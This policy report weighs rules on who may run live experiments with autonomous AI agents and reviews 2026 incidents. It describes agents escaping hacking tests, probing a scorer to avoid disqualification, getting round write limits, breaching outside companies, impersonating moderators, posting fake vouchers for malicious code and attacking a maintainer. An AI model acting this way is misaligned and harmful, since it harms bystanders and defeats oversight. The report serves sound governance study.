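# Restricting which organizations may run live experiments with autonomous AI agents

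## What counts as a live experiment with an AI agent?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or email, without a person approving each step. Companies sell agents that order groceries, book flights and write software. Researchers also run experiments on agents, sometimes on the open internet among people who never agreed to take part. Drug trials and work with dangerous pathogens also put outsiders at risk, and the law limits who may do either. Who may experiment with AI agents is much less settled. The question drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, when two AI companies and a British government institute each found that agents under test had acted against real outsiders. One possible response is to reserve such experiments for certain kinds of organization.

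Suppose a team wants to give 20 agents an email account each and one month to raise as much money as they can for a charity. The agents will write to strangers, and perhaps post on forums or open a donation page. The team won't read every message before it goes out. This plan is fairly harmless compared with other live experiments, but it raises almost every difficulty in regulating them.

### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

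According to *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), developers usually build an agent by wrapping a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in software known as scaffolding. The scaffolding prompts the model, turns its text output into a click, a command or a message, and feeds the result back as the next prompt. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or gets stuck. A charity's agent might send an appeal in one turn of the loop and answer a donor's reply in the next.

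There is no agreed test for when a system becomes an agent. Toner and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree: a system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. A regulator would need a cut-off, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of agents, provides an example. Among other things, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things as well as read them. The charity agents would easily meet both requirements.

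Autonomy is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates it from capability and grades it by how much the user stays involved, from directing all the work down to merely observing. The charity team could therefore make its agents far less autonomous without touching the model, simply by approving every email. (The essay uses "operator" for the most hands-on user. In the more common sense, the operator is whoever sets an agent running and gives it its goal, tools and accounts, however little that person does afterwards.)

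An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Many of the evaluations that matter here concern hacking. In a typical one, a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Since the task is an attack, testers normally run it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from their own systems. The isolation is often incomplete. OpenAI's technical report on an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face describes an environment in which agents could install software from an internal store and, for some tasks, read web pages through a controlled cache.

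Testers also switch safeguards off to learn what a model could do for someone who got round them. A commercial model usually comes with classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity. If the filters stay on during a hacking test, a low score may show only that they work. Some tests go further and use "helpful-only" models, versions without the usual safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) defends testing without the commercial safeguards but concedes that it is safe only with proper containment.

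Containment makes a test less realistic. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) argues that assessment should move from fixed benchmarks towards real-world tests that reflect how people will use agents. Good testing practice therefore favours fewer safeguards and more contact with the outside world, and people worry about that combination.

### Three ways an agent reaches outsiders

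A live experiment is a trial in which an agent can act on people or systems outside the experimenter's control. People and organizations outside that control are bystanders if they did not agree to take part. The setting is often a public environment, meaning one open to people who are not part of the experiment, such as the web, a forum or a code repository. The agent's actions can be purely digital. Toner and colleagues point out that such actions can do serious harm, as cybercrime does. The definition depends on what the agent can do rather than on what the experimenter intends, because experimenters' intentions vary considerably.

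Sometimes teams put agents in public on purpose. The charity plan is an example, and it closely resembles a real project, the AI Village, which gives agents their own computers and lets the public watch. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes how the first four agents chose a charity, opened a fundraising page and set up a Twitter account. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) calls the project a field experiment, closer to anthropology in a real village than to laboratory work. A permission rule fits this case best. The team knows before the first day that its agents will contact strangers, so it can describe the plan to an authority, which can refuse or ask for changes. But the team cannot list the bystanders, let alone ask for their consent.

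Other experiments give agents internet access only because they need it as a tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one such experiment. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff gave the agents access so they could download software for a hacking exercise, and did not foresee that the agents would use the connection on real people. Smaller teams may have little choice. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) used the real internet because its team could not afford to host a copy. After peer reviewers prompted them, the team audited the outgoing connections and found no unauthorized contact with third parties.

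Suppose the charity team rehearses first with invented donors, but gives its agents a browser to look up the charity's accounts. The agents could also use that browser to fill in a stranger's contact form. The team does not think of the rehearsal as a live experiment and would probably not apply for permission to hold it. A rule based on the experimenter's purpose would miss this rehearsal. Basing the rule on what the agent can reach would cover it, but would also cover nearly all of the enormous number of other tests that involve a browser.

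Letting agents read the web freely and requiring permission only when they can write to it would be an unreliable compromise, because agents given read access may still find ways to write. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches pages. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

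The hardest case for a permission rule is failed containment, where agents get out even though the testers meant to keep them in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes a sandbox escape, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems beyond the barrier, from a sandbox misconfiguration, in which the barrier has a gap that nobody noticed. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in the internal software store, while Anthropic's models got out because of a misconfiguration. According to their prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. For the charity team, a misconfiguration might be a mail server that somebody left connected during a rehearsal with fake inboxes.

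An organization that believes its test is sealed won't apply for permission to run a live experiment. A rule meant to cover failed containment therefore has to apply to supposedly sealed tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into outsiders' systems. With so many runs, licensing each one would be unworkable. Licensing the test facility, setting a containment standard, or making the tester pay for damage all look more practical, and the last two do not obviously depend on what kind of organization runs the test.

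### Where an experiment ends and a product begins

A start-up could sell the same 20 agents as a fundraising service. The agents would send the same emails to the same strangers, who could not tell whether the emails came from an experiment or a business. A rule that covers only experiments would restrict the team that keeps records and wants to learn something, but not the company.

Companies learn from product launches, and often plan to, so it is hard to separate experiments from products by saying that one aims at knowledge and the other at revenue. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* lists trusted-tester programmes, in which selected users try a system under real conditions, as a deployment strategy. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 publicly available agent products and found published, agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. Judging by the public record, the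 first serious test of the other 26 may have been their first months on sale. Staufer and colleagues also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. Most of these companies presumably meant trying out software at work, which is an experiment in the everyday sense and may well be a live one.

The software an agent runs on also does not show whether its use is an experiment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents for two weeks using OpenClaw, a free program that hobbyists run as a personal assistant. A law could look instead for a paying customer, a public release or a plan to publish results, but an organization can change any of these to suit itself. If experiments need permission and products do not, people will call their experiments products. A research exemption, a clause that takes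 research or research bodies out of a law's reach, would tempt them to call their products research.

### Who might be asking

The applicants fall into roughly seven groups:

- frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic
- other companies, from banks trying out an assistant to start-ups selling one
- third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build
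- government institutes such as AISI
- universities
- nonprofits
- individual operators, who may need little more than a laptop and a subscription.

The groups overlap. METR, which investigates how AI models behave, is both a nonprofit and a third-party evaluator. They also differ in size. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports that 73% of the developers in an earlier edition of the agent index were companies. That figure counts those who build agents, so it is only a rough guide to who experiments with them.

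A single experiment can also involve several of these groups. Anthropic's models reached the internet from an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluator, and OpenAI has disclosed incidents in tests that two outside partners ran on its models. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, lists several independent researchers alongside authors from a dozen institutions. Their agents ran on models from two companies and on machines rented from a third. The researchers had to distinguish an agent's owner, who configures it and can revoke its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model, and from everyone else who talks to the agent.

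In the charity plan, a professor might design the study, a volunteer might register the email accounts, a frontier developer might supply the model and a nonprofit would receive the money. If permission depends on the type of organization, the rule has to specify which of these participants must qualify. Clinical trial law handles this by requiring a sponsor, a person or organization that takes legal responsibility for starting and running the trial. The operator is the natural candidate for this role in an agent experiment, but an operator who rents a model only partly controls how it behaves.

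### Grounds for permission, and how strict it is

A status-based rule grants permission according to the type of organization applying. For example, it might allow the charity team to run its experiment at a university but not allow the same people to continue it on their own after leaving. Similar distinctions already exist by private arrangement. AISI could turn off the developers' filters, which ordinary customers cannot do, because it was a trusted testing partner.

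A conduct-based rule lets anyone run the experiment if they meet set conditions on how to run it. The charity agents might have to state that they are AI, stay under a daily limit on messages, and work only while someone who can stop them is watching. Experimenters sometimes impose such conditions on themselves. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post signed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), one of the AI Village's agents, mentions a rule from the project's human administrators against unsolicited outreach to people. A condition that strict would force the charity team to redesign most of its plan.

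A hazard-based rule sets stricter requirements for more dangerous agents and settings. Twenty agents running on a modest model with its filters on might need no permission, while the same 20 running on a model that can find unknown software flaws, with its filters off, would face heavy requirements even at a famous laboratory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates" that partly resemble this approach, since an outside body would issue them based on how a particular agent behaves. However, the certificates are meant to inform other developers and agents, and would not by themselves permit anything.

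Real rules can mix these grounds, for instance by opening a licence only to universities and then attaching conditions to it. How much a rule demands is a separate choice from the ground it rests on. The usual legal forms make a ladder, from the lightest to the strictest:

| Legal form | What the charity team must do | When its agents may start |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell an authority about the plan | At once, or after a fixed wait |
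| Registration | Enter itself or the experiment on an official list | After the entry, or after approval where the law requires it |
| Licence | Obtain permission, which the authority can later withdraw | After the authority agrees |
| Prohibition | Drop the plan, unless an exception applies | Never, or only within the exception |

Registration varies in strictness. It may be a formality that takes ten minutes online, or it may require prior approval, in which case it differs little from a licence. A restriction of any strictness can be based on any ground. For example, a law that only required private individuals to notify an authority, and exempted universities, would be status-based and mild, while a ban with an exception for government institutes would be status-based and about as severe as regulation gets. Stricter rules create a stronger reason for relocation, which means moving an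 experiment to another jurisdiction to avoid the rule. This is not hard to do when the experiment consists of 20 agents with email accounts.

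## Which kinds of organization have run these experiments, and what went wrong?

Six of the seven kinds of organization that might apply for permission have already run an experiment that reached outsiders and went wrong in some way. The exception is ordinary companies, such as banks and start-ups, though their cases may have gone unreported. The most serious incidents happened in 2026 during hacking tests run by organizations with excellent reputations.

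### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

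The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, built around flaws that nobody could have exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed one another's traces in the software store they all shared. About 1,200 of them then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

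Hundreds of agents apparently broke into an outside company, and METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly, and they apparently hoped to get round this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

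By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account on a second service to store stolen material, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attacker had accessed its data. Different activity by OpenAI's agents set off the company's own alarm on 19 July, and it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

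OpenAI had several warnings before the agent escape that began on 8 July. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get internet access it was not supposed to have. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software store until it failed. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the escape. Its investigation also found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

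METR's report is the best outside evidence on the case, but OpenAI set some of its limits. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though METR says it disclosed any redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The training incidents in May were outside the report's scope, and it discusses the activity of late June and early July only briefly, so the public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of the early warnings.

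### RubyGems and the German wiki

Trouble also arose outside hacking tests. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody flooded RubyGems, the public library of software written in the Ruby language, with more than 2,000 packages. The maintainers stopped new sign-ups for four days. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible.

Four months later Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, used evidence from the packages to argue that OpenAI's internal agents were responsible. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool rated a sample of them as entirely AI-written. Names are easy to fake, so the stronger evidence is that the packages used the same retrieval methods as agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own, and that a later batch, in June, targeted 49 of the same files. Willison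 (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this overlap the most convincing point. OpenAI was investigating the report in mid-September, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

The agents' purpose seems to have been to collect public documents from British local councils. While doing so, they abused a documentation service to run their own code and tried to steal the keys of RubyGems users. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the theft worked.

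OpenAI has acknowledged a case in which its agents took over a small German wiki run by volunteers. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts there, in which agents shared answers to web-lookup tasks and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had blocked the agents from writing to the internet, but they found a way to do it through ordinary page requests. They also impersonated the site's moderators. The posts date from May and June, but researchers found them only in late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI already knew. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was silent for weeks before it acknowledged the case.

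These two cases are difficult for anyone designing a permission rule, because looking things up on the web is among the most harmless tasks one can give an agent. A regulator who sorted applications by their stated purpose would probably approve it.

### Anthropic, Irregular and a shared test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and the search turned up the six runs already mentioned. Anthropic groups them into three incidents:

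- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the main public library for the Python language. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
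- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

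The two victims Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Those incidents would probably still be unknown if the company had not looked.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff as well as transcripts.

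All four happened in environments built by Irregular, whose other clients had problems too. In a test of OpenAI's models, a misconfiguration again left internet access open, and the models exploited a real website that they mistook for part of the exercise. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* dates this to 29 July. If that is right, it happened two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular of the same kind of fault. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment. Meta confirmed that its model had hacked another company during one of Irregular's tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google has also confirmed a case, which The Indian Express covered in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

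It's hard to attribute these failures to one type of organization. Irregular built the environments, but Anthropic wrote the prompts and concedes that either company could have checked the connections or watched the logs. A single supplier's mistake can therefore be counted as one evaluator's failure or as several developers' failures.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI's staff had deliberately left internet access open and the developers' filters off, so its incident involved no escape. Between 25 and 28 July, they ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

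In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the exercise. It invented several people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. According to AISI's technical report, when someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. A maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

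AISI's security team spotted the activity on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun about three days earlier. The team found it through general network monitoring, and nobody was watching the test itself. AISI says that open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it was too slow to revisit the decision. It published its account on 4 August and said that it intended METR to review the case independently, with the scope still to be settled. Anthropic plans its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

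### Experiments that were public on purpose

Universities, nonprofits and individuals have a different sort of record. In their best-known cases no barrier failed, because they put AI among strangers deliberately.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They wanted to test how persuasive a language model could be. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the recipient's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and nobody there had consented to an experiment.

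A university ethics committee reviewed the Zurich team's experiment and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment. The moderators went public in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team dropped its plan to publish. The experiment was not strictly a trial of autonomous agents, since the researchers say they read every comment before posting it, but it shows that people can approve each step and still wrong bystanders.

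The nonprofit Sage runs the AI Village. In late 2025, by Sage's own count, the village's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, but the agents had also made up most of the addresses, which limited how many people received them. Then, on Christmas Day, an agent assigned to perform acts of kindness sent an effusive thank-you note to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, who replied furiously in public. Sage told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email, which is the origin of the rule mentioned earlier. The harm was small, some wasted time and one very angry recipient, but the emails went out even though this was among the most closely watched agent experiments in existence.

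In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an individual's AI agent because the project wanted a human to be responsible for such contributions. The agent then looked into his background and published an article accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, as Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator later wrote to him, called the project a social experiment, and said that the agent had worked with very little supervision and that nobody had told it to attack him. Shambaugh still had nobody to hold responsible, because the operator wrote anonymously.

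### The cases side by side

| Type of organization and case | How outsiders were exposed | Prior review | Who discovered it | Harm | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: OpenAI, Hugging Face | Escape from a hacking test | In-house, despite earlier alarms | The victim, then OpenAI | Systems breached, data and code taken | By the victim, then OpenAI five days later |
| Frontier developer: OpenAI, German wiki and RubyGems (the latter attributed by researchers) | Agents on web-lookup tasks got round limits | None known | Outside researchers | Wiki overrun, sign-ups closed for four days, attempted key theft | By the researchers; OpenAI later acknowledged the wiki |
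| Frontier developer and evaluator: Anthropic with Irregular | Internet left open by mistake | In-house, connection not checked | Anthropic, searching old records | Outside systems breached, data and credentials taken | By Anthropic |
| Third-party evaluator: Irregular, testing OpenAI's models | Internet left open by mistake | None known | Irregular, which told OpenAI | A real website exploited | By OpenAI |
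| Government institute: AISI | Open internet by choice | In-house risk judgement, out of date | AISI's security team | Deception and attempted attacks, no lasting harm found | By AISI, a week later |
| University: Zurich | Deliberate posting | Ethics committee, advice not binding | Moderators, once the team told them | Forum users deceived and profiled | By the moderators |
| Nonprofit: Sage's AI Village | Deliberate public access | None known | Recipients and the project itself | Nuisance and false statements | Open from the start |
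| Individual: matplotlib case | Deliberate public access | None known | The victim | Personal attack in print | By the victim; operator anonymous |

### Why the record cannot rank types of organization

The record doesn't support ranking frontier developers as the most dangerous experimenters and nonprofits as the safest, though the harm column may suggest it. Comparing risks requires knowing how many live experiments each type of organization runs, as well as how many go wrong. Nobody knows how many experiments any of the types runs.

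It isn't clear how to count failures in these experiments. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 10 of 122 did, or about one in 12. This roughly 1,900-fold difference doesn't show that a government institute is that much more dangerous than an AI company, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, while AISI's covers a single hard exercise with the internet open throughout. OpenAI's case could count as one incident, as 700 misbehaving agents, or as a few per cent of all the agents launched. The bad runs also weren't independent, since AISI's agents left accounts and instructions behind for later agents to find, and OpenAI's recruited one another.

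No totals exist for the smaller operators. Hobbyists may be running thousands of agents without incident, or regularly causing minor problems that nobody traces back to them. Clean results seldom make the news, and *Agent Meltdowns*, which had a clean audit, is far less famous than the Zurich study. The table also omits ordinary companies, which may well run more agents among outsiders than everyone else combined.

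The types also use different models, and here AISI's numbers are more helpful, because they hold the institution and the exercises roughly constant. Of the 10 bad runs, one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

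The numbers are small, and most of the actions belong to one connected episode, so the percentages are rough. Still, the choice of model made a large difference within one organization. Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in Anthropic's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in OpenAI's. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, that model committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. No university has run Mythos 5 with its filters off, so the record can't show how universities would have done. Their results might look a lot like AISI's, or worse, since few universities have a security team that would catch the traffic.

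Disclosure is largely voluntary, which further distorts the picture. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that American state laws may not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in. They add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Anthropic has a longer entry in the table partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer that never searched would have a clean record. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though these cases may not have affected outsiders.

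Voluntary disclosure probably makes large organizations look better than they should, since they have more to lose. But their incidents are also easier to find, because they keep searchable logs and outside researchers have more reason to look for OpenAI's agents than for a hobbyist's. The RubyGems packages were traceable largely because so many carried the company's initials. An anonymous person's agents would have left no such signature, and the maintainers might have dismissed the packages as ordinary spam. It's unclear which bias is larger.

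### What can still be inferred

Developers, evaluators and a government institute have each failed at least once to keep their agents away from outsiders, which is enough to show that none of these kinds of organization can be relied on to do so. Yet these are the organizations that a rule based on status would be most likely to admit. Reserving live experiments for them would have stopped the Zurich study, the AI Village and the matplotlib agent, but allowed every break-in described above.

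That counts against such a rule, but less than it seems to. These organizations had the worst accidents partly because they do the most dangerous testing, which they do partly because others trust them with unreleased models and disabled filters. Their accidents can't show that anyone else would do the same work more safely. Models as capable as Mythos 5 will presumably become cheap and widely available soon, and hobbyists will then be able to cause harm that only a laboratory can cause today. A defender of status-based rules can fairly say that the rule is meant for that situation, and we can learn little about it from the cases so far.

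Similar faults turn up in different types of organization, which makes them better candidates for a cause of the incidents than an organization's legal form. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all gave agents tasks that had no legitimate solution, or seemed to have none. AISI's prompts sometimes led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the task, and Anthropic says it had never tested how its models would react to such an exercise. Nobody at AISI, Anthropic or Irregular was watching the runs closely enough to intervene, and the matplotlib operator was barely watching at all. Other organizations could check for each of these faults before starting a test. Nobody has shown that doing so would have prevented the incidents, and in some of AISI's runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

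Prior review has hardly been tested. Of the cases in the table, only Zurich's is known to have gone before an ethics committee, which identified the main problems but could not make anyone act on them. That outcome is better evidence of the committee's limited powers than of whether outside review works.

The type of organization may matter more after an accident than before it. AISI was able to shut everything down within an hour, and Anthropic was able to reconstruct a run from January and warn the victims. An individual with a rented model probably could do neither, and Shambaugh never learned who had set the agent on him. Yet OpenAI, despite its resources, learned of the Hugging Face break-in after the victim had announced it, and RubyGems apparently heard nothing from the company for four months. Willison suggests that OpenAI either could not find the RubyGems attack in its own logs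 or found it and chose not to disclose it. If OpenAI could not find it, even a frontier developer may be unable to determine what its agents have done to other people.

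## Who may run them under present law?

The European Union, the United States and Britain have no general licence requirement for live experiments with AI agents. A professor, a start-up or a hobbyist could run the 20 charity agents without asking an AI regulator, and would be held responsible afterwards for what the agents did. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that places heavier duties on riskier AI systems, comes closest to setting a rule about who may experiment.

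### Who may test a high-risk system in Europe

Apart from the few uses it bans, the Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 60 lets a company test such a system on real people before it goes on sale, to find out whether it meets the Act's requirements. According to a recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the aim is to get these systems onto the market faster, with guarantees for the people involved.

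Only "providers or prospective providers" may use Article 60. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Eligibility depends on the applicant's role, not the type of organization. Individuals and public bodies can be providers, and a university or hobbyist qualifies if they intend to release the system they are testing. A company that uses someone else's system can take part only as the provider's partner, and an outside evaluator or academic who wants to study someone else's product cannot use Article 60 independently. However, wrapping a commercial model in scaffolding arguably creates a new system, which would make many people providers.

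The conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* gives in full, follow the course of a test:

1. The provider writes a plan covering the test's aims, method, place, population, duration and monitoring. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product rules, in the country where the test will happen.
2. The authority approves or refuses. If it has not answered within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, except in countries whose law does not recognize tacit approval. There the provider has to wait for an authorization.
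3. The provider registers the test and receives an identification number valid across the EU. Tests of systems for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the EU database.
4. A provider from outside the EU appoints a legal representative inside it.
5. The people taking part give informed consent. Under Article 61 they must first learn the test's aims, its likely inconvenience, how long it will last and how to get the system's decisions reversed. They can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason. (Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people concerned.)
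6. The test runs for at most six months. The provider can extend it once, by up to six more, if it notifies the authority first and explains why. Qualified staff must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
7. After a serious incident, the provider reports to the authority and fixes the problem immediately, or else suspends or ends the test. It is liable for damage under existing EU and national law.

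Together these rules amount to a licence with strict conditions on conduct, though in some countries it is granted by default if the regulator does not respond within a month.

The charity agents would fail at least two of the conditions. The agents choose their own correspondents, so the team cannot get consent in advance, and nobody can reverse an email that a stranger has already read. The conditions suit a system that assesses a known group of people, such as one firm's job applicants. They protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test, and it is unclear whether receiving an agent's email counts as participating. If it does, the provider needed the recipient's consent before the agent wrote; otherwise, the consent rules do not protect bystanders.

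The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* widened this regime in July 2026. It extended Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I. It also inserted Article 60a for the products in Section B, which include vehicles and aircraft. Article 60a lets each member state set up a framework for tests, after notifying the Commission, but does not itself authorize any. Again, only providers and prospective providers are eligible. The provider and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Most of Article 60's other conditions carry over, but the one about reversing the system's decisions does not, presumably because some actions, such as a car's braking, cannot be undone. The new framework has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital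 Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

### Why most agent experiments fall outside Article 60

An agent that browses, writes emails or edits code does not count as high-risk merely because it is an agent. In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026). Article 60 does not apply to systems that are not high-risk, so it neither permits nor bans live experiments with them.

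Some agents may yet count as high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines would include a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything, unless the provider consistently rules out the high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. A commercial assistant that could sift job applications might therefore qualify. But the guidelines would not be binding even in final form, and a research team's agent with one narrow stated purpose, such as raising money for a charity, would probably not count as high-risk.

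The Act's definition of real-world testing excludes more experiments, because a test must be temporary, use the system for its intended purpose, and aim both to gather data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Studying whether 20 agents will lie to donors is reasonable research, but it does not obviously check whether the system meets those requirements.

Even providers of high-risk systems have little reason to apply for an Article 60 test at the moment. The EU has postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 and those for Annex I products to August 2028. Until then, a provider can apparently put a system straight into service without meeting the requirements that the test would check. The law therefore gives providers an incentive to relabel experiments as products.

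The EU also offers "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised programmes for trying out new systems, unlike the isolated computers that testers call sandboxes. They are not limited to high-risk systems and can include real-world testing under a plan agreed with the authority. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it oversees, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. This sandbox could suit OpenAI or Anthropic, though joining is optional. Admission is again limited to providers and prospective providers, so METR could not bring in OpenAI's agents on its own initiative.

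The Act's transparency rules may affect the charity plan more than Article 60 does. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. This rule regulates conduct and applies to products as much as to experiments.

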